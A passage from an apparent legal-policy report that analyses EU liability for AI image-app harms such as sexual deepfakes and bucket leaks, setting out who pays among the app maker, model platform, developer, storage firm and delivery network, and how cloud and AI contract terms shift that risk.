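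A single place to report would not make the reports identical. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a paper from the European technology industry association, argues that the different timelines force companies to file premature updates, and asks for one template across NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and several other laws. A lawyer at White & Case (2026) expects the entry point to have a limited effect because it will not cover every law that one incident can trigger. The same report could also lead to proceedings in several countries. Even under the Council's plan, the app company in failure B might send a GDPR report to its national entry point and a Cyber Resilience Act report to a separate EU platform.

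### Must a cloud firm act when it sees an open bucket?

Suppose the storage firm's own software, rather than a researcher, flags on Saturday that the app company's bucket is open to everyone. No provision expressly requires the firm to close it.

The firm has good reasons not to close the bucket itself. Many customers open buckets on purpose, for example to publish website images or public datasets, and the firm can't tell whether a bucket was opened by mistake without looking at the files. As a processor, it has to follow the customer's instructions, and closing an intentionally open bucket could take a working website offline. The firm may also be unable to tell whether anyone has copied the files, in which case it knows about a weakness but not yet about a breach that it must report.

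These reasons do not excuse silence. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor must help the controller with security, taking into account the information it has. It must also tell the controller immediately if it thinks an instruction infringes the GDPR. A mistaken setting may not be an instruction, but then the firm is giving strangers the customer's data without any instruction, which is worse for the firm. Once an employee or an automatic check has identified a bucket that probably contains private data, the firm should warn the customer, which takes almost no effort.

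Whether the firm has to look for open buckets is less certain. Article 32 refers to the state of the art, and large cloud firms already run automatic checks that read a bucket's settings without opening its files. AWS has also blocked public access to new buckets by default since April 2023. A large firm that did neither would find it hard to defend its measures as appropriate, but a small storage firm with a few hundred customers might be able to.

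The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), a draft of its position from June, could make this clearer by extending the GDPR's rule on data protection by default to processors. They would have to ensure that, by default, personal data do not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. The draft predates the October agreement, and the final law may not include this extension. It would make little difference to a storage firm whose buckets are private by default, since the app company's employee changed that setting. But it could matter a great deal to a company that hosts databases for AI-written apps, if those databases are public by default and their owners don't know they exist.

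## Who must compensate a person who is harmed

Neither the AI Act nor the NIS2 Directive gives victims a right to compensation. The Digital Services Act gives one only to users of a service who are harmed because it broke its duties under the Act, so the woman in failure A may not qualify. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act, has argued that fines can punish infringements without compensating victims (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

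Victims therefore have to rely on the GDPR, product liability law or their country's tort law (the general law of civil wrongs). They can combine these claims, but courts should not compensate them twice for the same loss.

### Compensation under the GDPR

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage because of an infringement can claim compensation from the controller or the processor. The damage can be material, such as lost wages, or non-material, such as distress. The claimant has to prove the infringement, the damage and the link between them. The controller or processor then avoids liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

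A processor is liable only if it broke a GDPR duty that applies specifically to processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. A storage firm that kept its systems secure and followed the app company's instructions owes the victims nothing under this article.

If several companies took part in the same processing and share responsibility for the damage, each owes the victim the full sum. Suppose in failure B the storage firm ignores the researcher's warning, and a second stranger copies the bucket a week later. A court awards €100 to each of 10,000 people for the second copying and puts three quarters of the blame on the app company. Each person can collect the whole €100 from the storage firm, which can then recover €75 of it from the app company. If everyone does so, the storage firm would pay €1 million and be owed €750,000 by a company with a turnover of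 €4 million. If the app company goes bankrupt, the storage firm bears the loss instead of the victims.

### What the Court of Justice counts as damage

An infringement alone does not entitle a person to compensation, as the Court of Justice held in May 2023 in *Österreichische Post*, a case about a postal company that had guessed people's political leanings. But the court also held that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, so courts can't reject a claim merely because the distress was minor.

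In the case of the hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court decided that fear of misuse after a leak can be damage in itself, but national courts must check that the fear is well founded. A purely hypothetical risk is not enough, as the Court held in *MediaMarktSaturn* (January 2024), where a shop had handed a customer's papers to the wrong person, who returned them within about half an hour, apparently without reading them. In *Quirin Privatbank* (September 2025), the Court confirmed that feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves them and shows that the infringement caused them.

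The people in failure B have a much stronger claim to compensation than the shop's customer, because the logs show that a stranger copied the files. In *juris* (April 2024), the Court held that a controller does not escape liability merely by blaming a mistake by someone acting under its authority, so the app company can't excuse itself by blaming the employee who opened the bucket.

Compensation can be small. Article 82 only covers the damage, so a reckless company owes no more than a careless one for the same damage. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for loss of control over data alone, in a case about details copied from Facebook profiles. Someone whose intimate pictures leaked could claim much more, but would have to show how the leak affected them.

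### When the app is a defective product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026; a correction published in May moved the cut-off by one day. The image app therefore falls under the new rules. An older app would too if a later change, such as a new image model, made it riskier and altered its purpose or performance in a way its maker had not foreseen.

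According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The app company is therefore a manufacturer. So is a white-label seller, because the directive includes anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer by putting their name on a product. Under the AI Act, the position of a seller that changes only the logo is uncertain. The directive doesn't apply to open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

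### Are cloud inference and cloud storage components?

The directive treats a "related service" as a component of a product, although it does not cover services as such. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform at least one of its functions. The preamble's examples include live traffic data for a navigation system and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. The service must also be within the manufacturer's control, for instance because the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its integration.

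Cloud inference, or running the model on the platform's machines, easily meets this test because the app can't draw anything without it and the app company connected it deliberately. The model is probably also a component, since it is software, which would make its developer a component manufacturer.

Cloud storage is harder to classify, but on balance the storage behind an app's picture library should qualify as a related service. Saving and reopening pictures are functions of the app, and the app can't perform them without the bucket, so the definition fits. The preamble's reason for the rule is that related services determine a product's safety as much as its other components do, and general storage space may seem too remote from safety. But the directive also provides compensation for destroyed data, and storage largely determines whether data survive. The Cyber Resilience Act leaves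 out general cloud storage because the app's maker did not design it, but the Product Liability Directive has no such condition.

If the storage firm argues that it is not liable because it manufactures nothing, that argument should still fail. Article 8 makes "the manufacturer of a defective component" liable and does not mention providers of related services, which the directive lists separately in its definition of an economic operator. But the directive defines a component to include related services, and according to the preamble, the purpose of the rule is to extend no-fault liability to them.

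The delivery network is probably outside the directive, because the app could still serve its pictures straight from the bucket without it, only more slowly. The preamble also excludes internet access services, and a delivery network is more like those than like a smart fridge's temperature control.

### Joint liability and defences

Suppose a fault in the storage firm's software destroys a user's family pictures, and she pays a specialist €300 to recover them. The faulty storage makes the app defective, so she can claim the €300 from either company, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. She would have no claim if the app company restored the pictures from a backup for free, or if she used the pictures for work, even occasionally.

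A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect lies in software, updates or a related service that it still controls, which covers most of what can go wrong in a cloud app. It can also avoid liability by proving that a legal requirement caused the defect, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The developer, as maker of a component, has a further defence if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the app company's instructions, for example because the app company switched off a safety filter.

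If a product was defective, a hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim's own negligence can. No contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the victim, even if the companies involved have agreed on caps and indemnities among themselves. However, the directive lets a small software maker and a company that builds the software into its product agree that the company won't seek repayment from the software maker.

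### Why sexual deepfakes mostly fall outside the directive

The directive provides compensation only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Under its preamble, an invasion of privacy does not by itself trigger liability, and a data leak is not the same as destruction of data. Most people harmed in failure B therefore have no claim under the directive. For example, it does not cover the lost reputation of a person defamed by a chatbot or the infringement of a songwriter's copyright.

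According to the preamble, the content of files is also not a product. The Court of Justice took a similar view of the old directive in *Krone* (2021), holding that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Feng concludes in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* that generated outputs are not products and that personality rights, such as the right to one's image, fall entirely outside the directive.

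This is right for the humiliation the woman in failure A suffered, but there may be an exception for psychological injury. The directive counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as personal injury, and it protects anyone a product injures, not only its users. If a doctor diagnoses depression caused by the picture, the woman could argue that the defective product is the app, which lacked safeguards against sexual deepfakes, rather than the picture. A court could reply that the content of the picture did the harm, as the advice did in *Krone*. Her argument is stronger than the newspaper reader's, because the AI Act expressly requires the safeguards that the app lacked.

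The directive would then help her prove her case. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, such as tests of its filter, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm she suffered, though it might not treat the AI Act's ban as a product safety requirement. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

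### Countries that have missed the start

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, as of late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished turning the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest ahead. Seven, including France and Ireland, were at an early stage. The law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some countries will have caught up since, but Austria's draft was open for comment until 12 November, and Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December.

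The delay matters because a directive binds member states, not companies. If a country has no new law when the app harms someone, the victim can't use the directive itself against the app company. Courts must interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but under the old rules it was often unclear whether software was a product. The victim may also have a claim against the state for the delay.

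The national laws will also differ in places where the directive was supposed to make them uniform. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for the presumption in complex cases, and that Denmark wants to keep its own liability rules for distributors. Finland also plans to continue refusing the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the directive allows.

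### Fault under national law

Claims over privacy, image and reputation fall mainly under national law. In most cases the victim must show that a company acted wrongfully, usually through negligence. Courts also differ over how much to award for humiliation. A German court can consider how serious the fault was when it compensates a grave violation of personality rights under German law, but not when it applies Article 82 of the GDPR. The woman in failure A therefore has good reason to claim under both.

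Feng proposes that German courts treat companies offering generative AI much as they treat internet intermediaries. On this view, the AI system creates the output, so the company is liable only if it neglected a duty to prevent the infringement. That duty would usually begin when a victim notified the company of a specific infringement, or when the infringement was obvious. A company whose app had a heightened risk of infringement would have to look for infringements without waiting for a complaint.

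Courts have sometimes been stricter. The Kiel Regional Court held the operator of a business information portal directly responsible for false statements that its software produced automatically, without asking whether the operator knew about them. Feng considers this excessive because it would force companies to check every output. The judgment was still open to appeal when Feng wrote. Feng also discusses a Chinese case in which a Hangzhou court held that an image platform could be liable without notice because its users could train and share add-ons that reliably reproduced Ultraman, a protected character.

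Feng's general rule is too lenient for sexual deepfakes now that the AI Act requires safeguards before the first complaint. An app that alters photographs of real people also fits Feng's exception for riskier services. Under the German civil code, the woman could also claim damages on the separate ground that the app company broke a law meant to protect people like her. The ban seems to be such a law, but the courts have not yet decided.

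Feng would impose no duty to act on developers that sell to businesses or release open models, even after a victim complains, because their customers control how the model is used. This reasoning is fair for the developer in the example, which never sees a prompt, but it is a poor reason to exempt a platform, which processes every request and can close a customer's account.

### The directive that never came

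The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault claims easier to prove, and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let a court presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. Feng explains that the claimant would first have had to prove the fault, or have the court presume it, and that the fault would have had to breach a duty directly intended to prevent the damage. The proposal also had rules on disclosing evidence about high-risk systems.

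Without the directive, national law determines who must prove fault, what standard of care applies and how to prove causation. The directive would have unified little of this, because it dealt mainly with evidence. It would have helped the woman in failure A only a little. The app isn't high-risk, so the disclosure rules would not have applied, and she can easily show that the app made the picture. Her difficulty is proving that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

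The withdrawal is a greater loss for someone harmed by an opaque system in a less visible way, such as through an unfair score on a loan application. EU countries also lack a uniform rule for choosing which country's law governs claims like the woman's, because the EU regulation that settles this for torts excludes violations of privacy and personality rights. If the app company is in Spain and she lives in Poland, the Polish court uses Polish rules to decide which law governs her claim.

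Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialists and Greens want the proposal back, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Her reply does not answer the objection about compensation, because the AI Act provides none. Commissioner Jozef Síkela explained the Commission's decision to Parliament by saying that national governments had been very reluctant and that nobody expected an agreement soon, as Soares reports.

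### Finding out who was in the chain

The woman may know only the app's name. Article 15 of the GDPR lets her ask the app company for a copy of her data and for information about who receives it, including processors. In January 2023, in another case against the Austrian postal company, the Court of Justice held that a controller must name the actual recipients on request, unless it cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The app company could hardly claim that it cannot identify them, because it must have those names ready anyway.

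The answer should name the platform, the storage firm and the delivery network, but not necessarily the developer, which received none of her data. She can also ask where the company got her photograph. If answering would reveal the man's identity, the company has to weigh his rights and may insist on a court order.

If she can't identify a manufacturer, importer or similar company in the EU, product liability law also lets her ask any distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

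### A developer sued over another company's app

No EU judgment seems to have made a model developer pay for pictures that a third party's app produced, but plaintiffs in the United States are testing such a claim. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in a federal court in California on 16 March 2026 (Quartz). They allege that a man used their photographs to make sexual images of them as minors with a third-party app that ran on xAI's model under licence. They also allege that licensing to outside developers allowed xAI to distance itself from liability (SFist, 2026).

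The plaintiffs' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), say xAI's own servers produced the images the app's customers requested. The suit relies on California law, a federal law against trafficking, and Masha's Law, which lets people sue over certain sexual crimes committed against them as minors. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, and none of the laws applies in the EU.

By July the plaintiffs had added Stability AI, another developer, as a defendant over its open-weight models (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). Lieff Cabraser alleges that Stability AI trained the models on child sexual abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards, and that makers of "nudify" apps built on them. In a separate case, two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies in November over sexualised images that Grok itself generated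 (AP, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*).

The claim against xAI is a limited precedent for the developer in the example. If the allegations are true, xAI was both the developer and the platform, so it handled each request and could have blocked it. In the example, only the platform could do that. The claim against Stability AI is a better test for a developer that supplies a model and never sees how people use it. It is also harder to win, because the plaintiffs must connect a decision about training or release to pictures that others later made with somebody else's software.

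### The claims in failures A and B

| Defendant | Failure A: the woman in the picture | Failure B: people in the copied files |
|---|---|---|
| App company | GDPR damages for making and publishing an intimate picture without her consent; damages and a court order under national law; product liability only for a diagnosed illness | GDPR damages for inadequate security |
| Platform | GDPR damages if it broke a processor's duty; national claim if it ignored known abuse | None, since its systems did not leak |
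| Developer | Probably none, unless a defect in the model caused a diagnosed illness | None |
| Storage firm | Damages only if it failed to act promptly on a notice; a court order in any case | GDPR damages only if it broke its own duties, for example by ignoring the warning |
| Delivery network | Damages only if it kept its copy after learning that the original was gone; a court order in any case | None |

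The woman should first sue the app company and the man who made the picture. He is the most to blame, and he may be a joint controller because he published it, but he may have little money. The app company can't count on the hosting exemption against her claims. It also can't avoid liability under Article 82 just because the man misused its app, since its own software generated the picture.

In the original failure B, the storage firm warned the app company promptly, so the victims can claim only against the app company and the stranger, whom they may never find. If the app company can't pay, they may get nothing. Even if it can, €100 won't cover a lawyer's fee, so people who can prove only a loss of control over their data will in practice need a collective action. A 2020 directive requires every member state to make collective actions available to consumers, but someone who merely appears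 in a friend's uploaded photograph may not count as a consumer of the app, and might have to sue alone.

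## What contracts move from one company to another

A company that pays a victim may try to recover the money from another company in the chain. The contracts between them largely determine how much it gets back.

A contract can settle which company ultimately pays, but not who owes a duty to a victim or a regulator. The AWS Customer Agreement dated 1 June (AWS, 2026) gives outsiders almost no rights. The woman in failure A can't use it to enforce AWS's rules against the app company, and no company can cite a liability cap against her. Courts in some countries may refuse to enforce a promise to reimburse another company's fine.

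### What the standard terms say

The table compares one cloud firm with two developers. The AWS column also draws on the 11 May version of AWS's (2026) Service Terms. AWS changes these often, and ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks online terms, recorded a version dated 13 October. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are undated, and the table gives them as they stood on 23 November 2026.

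OpenAI's indemnity for outputs comes from its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. The other OpenAI entries come from the services agreement it used from May 2025, which a new version replaced on 1 January 2026. The new version still gives customers ownership of outputs and excludes indirect losses, according to quotations on ConductAtlas, but customers should check the other clauses against the current text.

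| | AWS | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns outputs | AWS claims no rights in customers' content | Customer | Customer |
| Who answers for their lawfulness | Customer | Customer, "solely" | Customer must assess them before using or sharing them |
| Acceptable use | AWS's policies and the law | OpenAI's policies, the law and other people's rights | Usage policy, the law and a list of supported countries |
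| Grounds for suspension | Security risk, possible liability for anyone, breach, unpaid bills, insolvency | Legal requirement, breach, security emergency, unpaid bills | Risk to the service, breach, illegality, much higher costs, loss of a vendor |
| Wrappers and resellers | Customer answers for its users; no resale | Apps allowed; no resale of account access or API keys | Apps allowed; no resale without approval |
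| Developer or cloud firm covers | Intellectual property claims, including over outputs of listed AI services | Intellectual property claims, including over outputs | Intellectual property claims, including over outputs and training data |
| Customer covers | Claims over its own or its users' use | Claims over its app, its content or its breaches | Claims over its inputs or forbidden use |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees for the service at fault | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
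| Outside the cap | Indemnities; in the EU, also gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities |

All three companies cap their liability at a year's fees and exclude indemnities from the cap. Each side indemnifies the other, but the customer's indemnity is usually broader. The companies cover only intellectual property claims, while the customer may have to cover almost any claim arising from its app.

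### The user's act becomes the app company's act

The hosting exemption excuses a storage firm for content it didn't know about, but cloud terms don't excuse the app company in the same way. Under its Customer Agreement, AWS treats a customer as having done anything the customer permits or helps someone else to do with the services. If the storage firm in the example used these terms, the sexualised picture would count as the app company's own breach from the moment the man made it, however good the filter was.

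The storage firm could then suspend the account immediately on notice. If the woman sued the storage firm, the app company would have to pay for the firm's defence, any damages, and the hours the firm's staff spent answering court orders connected with her claim.

AWS's Service Terms have a gentler procedure for a single file. AWS notifies the customer of prohibited content and may remove it if the customer hasn't done so within two business days. A notice sent on a Friday afternoon could give the customer until Tuesday, which is too slow for a sexual deepfake that strangers are opening. However, AWS can remove illegal content without prior notice, so the contract wouldn't stop it from acting as fast as the Digital Services Act requires.

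The app company can impose the same terms on its own users. Those terms give it little protection in failure A, because the man may have no money and consumer law lets courts strike out unfair terms. In practice, the app company often bears the cost.

### Passing rules down the chain

A flow-down clause obliges a company to impose the same duties on its own subcontractors, as the GDPR requires of a processor that engages a sub-processor. Developers also use these clauses to reach the users of their customers' apps. Anthropic requires its customers to warn users not to rely on factual claims in outputs without checking them. OpenAI is stricter about a feature that creates synthetic voices. Customers must disclose that a voice is artificial, must not intentionally remove OpenAI's indicators of AI origin, and must make their users follow the same rules. An app that lost those indicators through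 careless compression, as in failure C, might not breach the contract, because the removal wasn't intentional. It could still breach the AI Act's marking rule, which applies regardless of intent.

In a white-label service, the builder may be the only company that has a contract with the developer. It therefore has to write these duties into its contract with the seller, or the seller may never learn of them. The resale bans let the builder sell its own app, but the less the app adds to the model, the more it looks like resale. Under the May 2025 agreement, a builder that gave the seller its OpenAI key would be in breach no matter how much its app added.

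### What an indemnity for outputs covers

If a picture from the app closely resembles a photographer's work, the photographer may sue the app company. A developer's indemnity for outputs is a promise to defend its customer, here the app company, against such a claim and pay any resulting judgment. The promise is valuable because the developer chose the training data, which the app company usually can't inspect.

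OpenAI excludes six situations from its promise to API customers:

- The customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output probably infringed someone's rights.
- They switched off or ignored OpenAI's filters or other safety features.
- Somebody modified the output or used it together with other companies' products.
- The customer had no right to use the input, such as an uploaded photograph.
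- The claim concerns a trademark and the use of the output in trade.
- The output came from a third party's content.

An API wrapper always combines the model with the app company's own software, and the image app also compresses every picture it shows. Read literally, the exclusion for modified or combined outputs would therefore leave hardly any wrapper with an indemnity. A court might well reject that reading, because OpenAI makes the promise specifically to API customers, who use an API to build something around the model. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower and applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification or combination. Compressing a picture wouldn't cause the resemblance to the photograph, so the app company would keep its cover under that wording.

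Neither promise would help in failure A, because the woman's claim concerns her privacy and image. If she sued the developer, terms like OpenAI's from May 2025 would require the app company to cover the developer's costs. Neither developer offers any indemnity for beta services, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for them at $1,000, or the year's fees if those are lower.

### Models bought through a platform

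The app company reaches its image model through a managed model platform, so both the platform's terms and the model developer's terms can apply. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* gathers the terms of the developers on its platform as of June 2026. Anthropic, Cohere and Twelve Labs sell their own models there, under terms dated July or August 2025, although AWS runs the models and collects the fees. AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models itself, but classes them as third-party content, for which it gives no warranties.

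The model company's terms and the platform's terms leave a gap between them. Twelve Labs' terms exclude AWS from any liability under them, while Cohere accepts no responsibility for the disclosure or deletion of customers' data on the platform. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for platforms that other companies run. An app company therefore has to work out whether the model or the platform caused a problem before it knows which contract to use. It may not be able to tell, because the model company and the platform company hold the evidence.

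Stability AI's terms on Bedrock are the closest match to the image app because they cover image models. They make the customer solely responsible for its use of the service, including sharing pictures, and forbid sexual content. The indemnity clause protects only Stability AI, and the terms limit the company's liability to $10,000 or twelve months' payments, whichever is higher. An app company on these terms would have to pay the photographer itself.

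Cloud firms protect customers against claims over some outputs, mainly those of their own models. The AWS list of covered services, as ConductAtlas recorded it in August 2026, begins with Amazon's Nova models. Of the models available through its Vertex AI interface, Google Cloud lists only its own as covered, such as Gemini, Imagen and Veo. This gives a small app company a reason to choose the platform's own model even if a competitor's produces better images.

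A developer can also cut off a customer whose prompts it never sees. Twelve Labs can require AWS to suspend a customer's access to its models if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its rules, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

### What contracts cannot change

If faulty storage destroys a user's family pictures, a clause in the storage firm's terms that excludes liability for lost content does not affect her claim under the Product Liability Directive.

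AWS automatically includes the terms that the GDPR requires in a processor's contract, through an addendum to its Service Terms. OpenAI (2025) does the same in an addendum that took effect on 1 January 2026, and its Irish company is the contracting party for customers in the European Economic Area. The storage firm and the app company can't agree to drop these terms. However, the GDPR doesn't expressly forbid them from capping what they owe each other, and it is unclear whether a cap can limit a company's right to recover the other's share after compensating victims.

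The EU's Data Act, which regulates access to data and its use, restricts some liability caps between businesses. It has applied since 12 September 2025. Under Article 13, an unfair term on liability for breaching data-related obligations does not bind a company if the other side imposed it. A term is always unfair if it excludes or limits liability for intentional acts or gross negligence. AWS's exception for EU customers is consistent with this rule. A term that "inappropriately" limits liability for a breach is presumed unfair, but the cloud firm can rebut the presumption.

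A small company can easily miss the condition for this protection. A term counts as imposed only if the customer tried to negotiate it and couldn't influence it, so an app company that just clicked "accept" may have no protection. Before accepting, it should write to the storage firm to ask for a higher cap and keep the reply, or a record that none came.

The Data Act also makes it easier to switch cloud providers. A contract can't require more than two months' notice to start switching, and the move should normally take at most 30 days. The customer must then have at least 30 more days to retrieve its data, after which the old provider has to erase it. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. These rules make it practical for the image app to move its stored pictures, though its prompts and filters may not work as well with a new model. The right to switch gives the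 app company some bargaining power before a leak, but none over the costs of a leak that has already happened.

### A €400,000 leak

Suppose the storage firm ignores a researcher's warning about an open bucket, and a stranger copies the files. The victims' valid claims total €400,000. A court puts 60% of the fault on the app company, which opened the bucket, and 40% on the storage firm. The app company has paid the storage firm €30,000 over the past twelve months, and the contract caps liability at that amount. The figures are invented.

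Without a cap, the app company would bear €240,000 and the storage firm €160,000. With the cap, the split depends on whom the victims sue, because under the GDPR each company owes them the full sum.

| Situation | App company bears | Storage firm bears |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | €240,000 | €160,000 |
| Cap, and the app company pays the victims | €370,000 | €30,000 |
| Cap, and the storage firm pays the victims | €240,000 | €160,000 |
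| The same, but the app company must also indemnify the storage firm | €400,000 | €0 |
| App company insolvent, with creditors receiving 10% | €24,000 | €376,000 |

In the second row, the app company pays €400,000 and can recover only €30,000 of the storage firm's €160,000 share. It bears 92.5% of the loss even though it was 60% at fault. In the third row, the storage firm pays the victims and recovers the app company's €240,000 share. The storage firm still bears its own €160,000 because the cap limits only what it owes the app company. These figures assume that the cap doesn't also limit what the app company owes the storage firm. If it did, the storage firm would recover only €30,000 and bear €370,000.

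A broad indemnity like the one in the AWS agreement avoids that risk for the storage firm and could shift the whole loss to its customer. A court might refuse to enforce it in full, since the GDPR makes each company responsible for its own part in the damage. The AWS terms for EU customers also remove the indemnity and the cap where the cloud firm was grossly negligent. Ignoring a precise warning for a week might qualify. The app company's lawyers would then focus mainly on proving gross negligence, which would be worth €130,000 in the second row and €160,000 in the fourth.

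If the app company goes bankrupt before paying anything, the victims can collect the whole €400,000 from the storage firm. The firm can then claim €240,000 from the bankrupt company, but if creditors get 10% of what they are owed, it would receive only €24,000, and no cap limits its loss. If the storage firm had done nothing wrong, the victims could claim only against the bankrupt company and would share €40,000 at the same rate.

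The cap could also be much lower than in this example, because AWS counts only the fees the customer paid for the service at fault in the twelve months before the liability arose. Failure B happens in February 2027, a few weeks after the app's launch, so the cap might be a single month's fee of €2,500.

### Do the terms push risk onto the smallest company?

Lilian Edwards and colleagues studied the terms of a range of generative AI companies in early 2023 and concluded that the companies were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks, although their own models generate the content. In March 2025, the contract-rating company TermScout published data with Stanford's CodeX centre showing that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. A small app company usually can't change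 such terms and may not find better ones elsewhere, since it is mostly choosing between similar contracts.

The reply is that the app company knows best how its app is used. It decides whether users may upload photographs of real people, how strict the filter is and how long to keep the pictures. The storage firm sees only files, and can't tell a customer with pictures of lighthouses from one with intimate photographs. It charges both the same price, which would be hard to do if it had to insure each customer's business. On this view, careful customers would then be paying for careless ones.

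This argument is convincing for failure A, which depended entirely on how the app company designed and supervised its app. It is much weaker when the storage firm's own security fails, because the firm knows more than its customer about the cause and how to prevent it.

The claim about prices also depends on how common leaks are. In the example, removing the cap would cost the storage firm up to €130,000 more per leak. If one customer in 500 had such a leak each year, the firm could cover the extra cost by charging every customer €260 more, less than 1% of a €30,000 bill. It would have to raise the price by 10% only if about one customer in 43 did.

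A cap is easier to justify when a single fault affects every customer. If an error in the storage firm's own software exposed 1,000 customers like this one, the claims could reach €400 million, while those customers paid the firm €30 million a year. A modest price rise would not cover that, and a bankrupt storage firm would not help its customers or the victims. This is a reason to limit the total the firm owes for one incident, or to set a higher cap for security failures, but not to limit its liability to one customer's annual fee after it ignored a warning. The OpenAI agreement of May 2025 goes a small way in this direction by letting customers claim indirect losses when OpenAI breaches its security commitments, but the cap of twelve months' fees still applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

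## Whether infrastructure contractors should have wider duties

A claim or a contract is worth little against an app company that nobody can find. Many nudification sites, which undress people in uploaded photographs, have anonymous or offshore owners. Yet a storage firm or delivery network that serves such a site owes victims little until it learns of a specific picture or receives an order. Several researchers and politicians want these companies to do more. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

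- Harmful AI services depend on a small number of hosts, delivery networks, domain registrars, app stores and payment firms.
- These companies can cut a service off within hours, while a regulator may never reach an operator in Belize.
- They earn money from the service.
- They should therefore have to check their customers, or be liable if they fail to prevent the harm.

### The Agora audit and its proposals

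The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation made a European version of this argument in October 2026. Between 26 and 30 September, Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities or covert photographs. They count 50 MEPs as depicted in or associated with such material. Forty-six of them are women, about one in six of the women in Parliament.

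That total combines very different cases. Manipulated sexual pictures of eight MEPs, all women, were online. For 22 MEPs, a "gateway" page showed their portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. Many of the other results were leftover search entries, some for pages that may never have held a picture. Searches for ten MEPs still returned results from CFAKE, a site that authorities had seized in June. The audit is therefore good evidence that search engines are slow to drop seized sites, but weaker evidence about hosts, because the researchers did not record which companies served the 200 sites.

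Shultz and colleagues point out that the DSA's strictest duties miss most of the abuse, which is on small and often offshore sites. They want app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to have due-diligence duties, partly through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law. They also propose "failure to prevent" liability on the British model, and want search engines to remove every result for a domain once authorities seize it.

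The UK's Bribery Act doesn't transfer easily to infrastructure contractors. It makes a company liable if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. A nudification site, however, is its host's customer and doesn't act on the host's behalf. Anti-money-laundering rules are a closer precedent because they require banks to identify their customers and watch for suspicious activity. But banks have responded to those rules by closing the accounts of lawful customers who looked risky.

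### Which companies the sites depend on

Researchers have counted the sites' suppliers several times since 2025. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, covers 85 sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* covers ten of the most visited. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, examines 181. Cole's *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (2026) reports on a study by Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale of 88 sites that publish the finished pictures. The latest count, by Agora and Indicator, is from December 2026.

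| Count | Sites | Hosting and delivery | Google's services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, July 2025 | 85 nudification sites | Amazon or Cloudflare on 62 | Sign-in on 53 |
| Indicator, late 2025 | 10 of the most visited | Cloudflare on 5 | Sign-in on 6 |
| ISD, March 2026 | 181 nudification sites | Cloudflare on 104, Vercel on 28 | Tag Manager, which loads analytics and advertising code, on 93 |
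| Morgan, Farid and Nightingale, early 2026 | 88 sites with finished pictures | Cloudflare the largest supplier | Certificates and advertising space for most |
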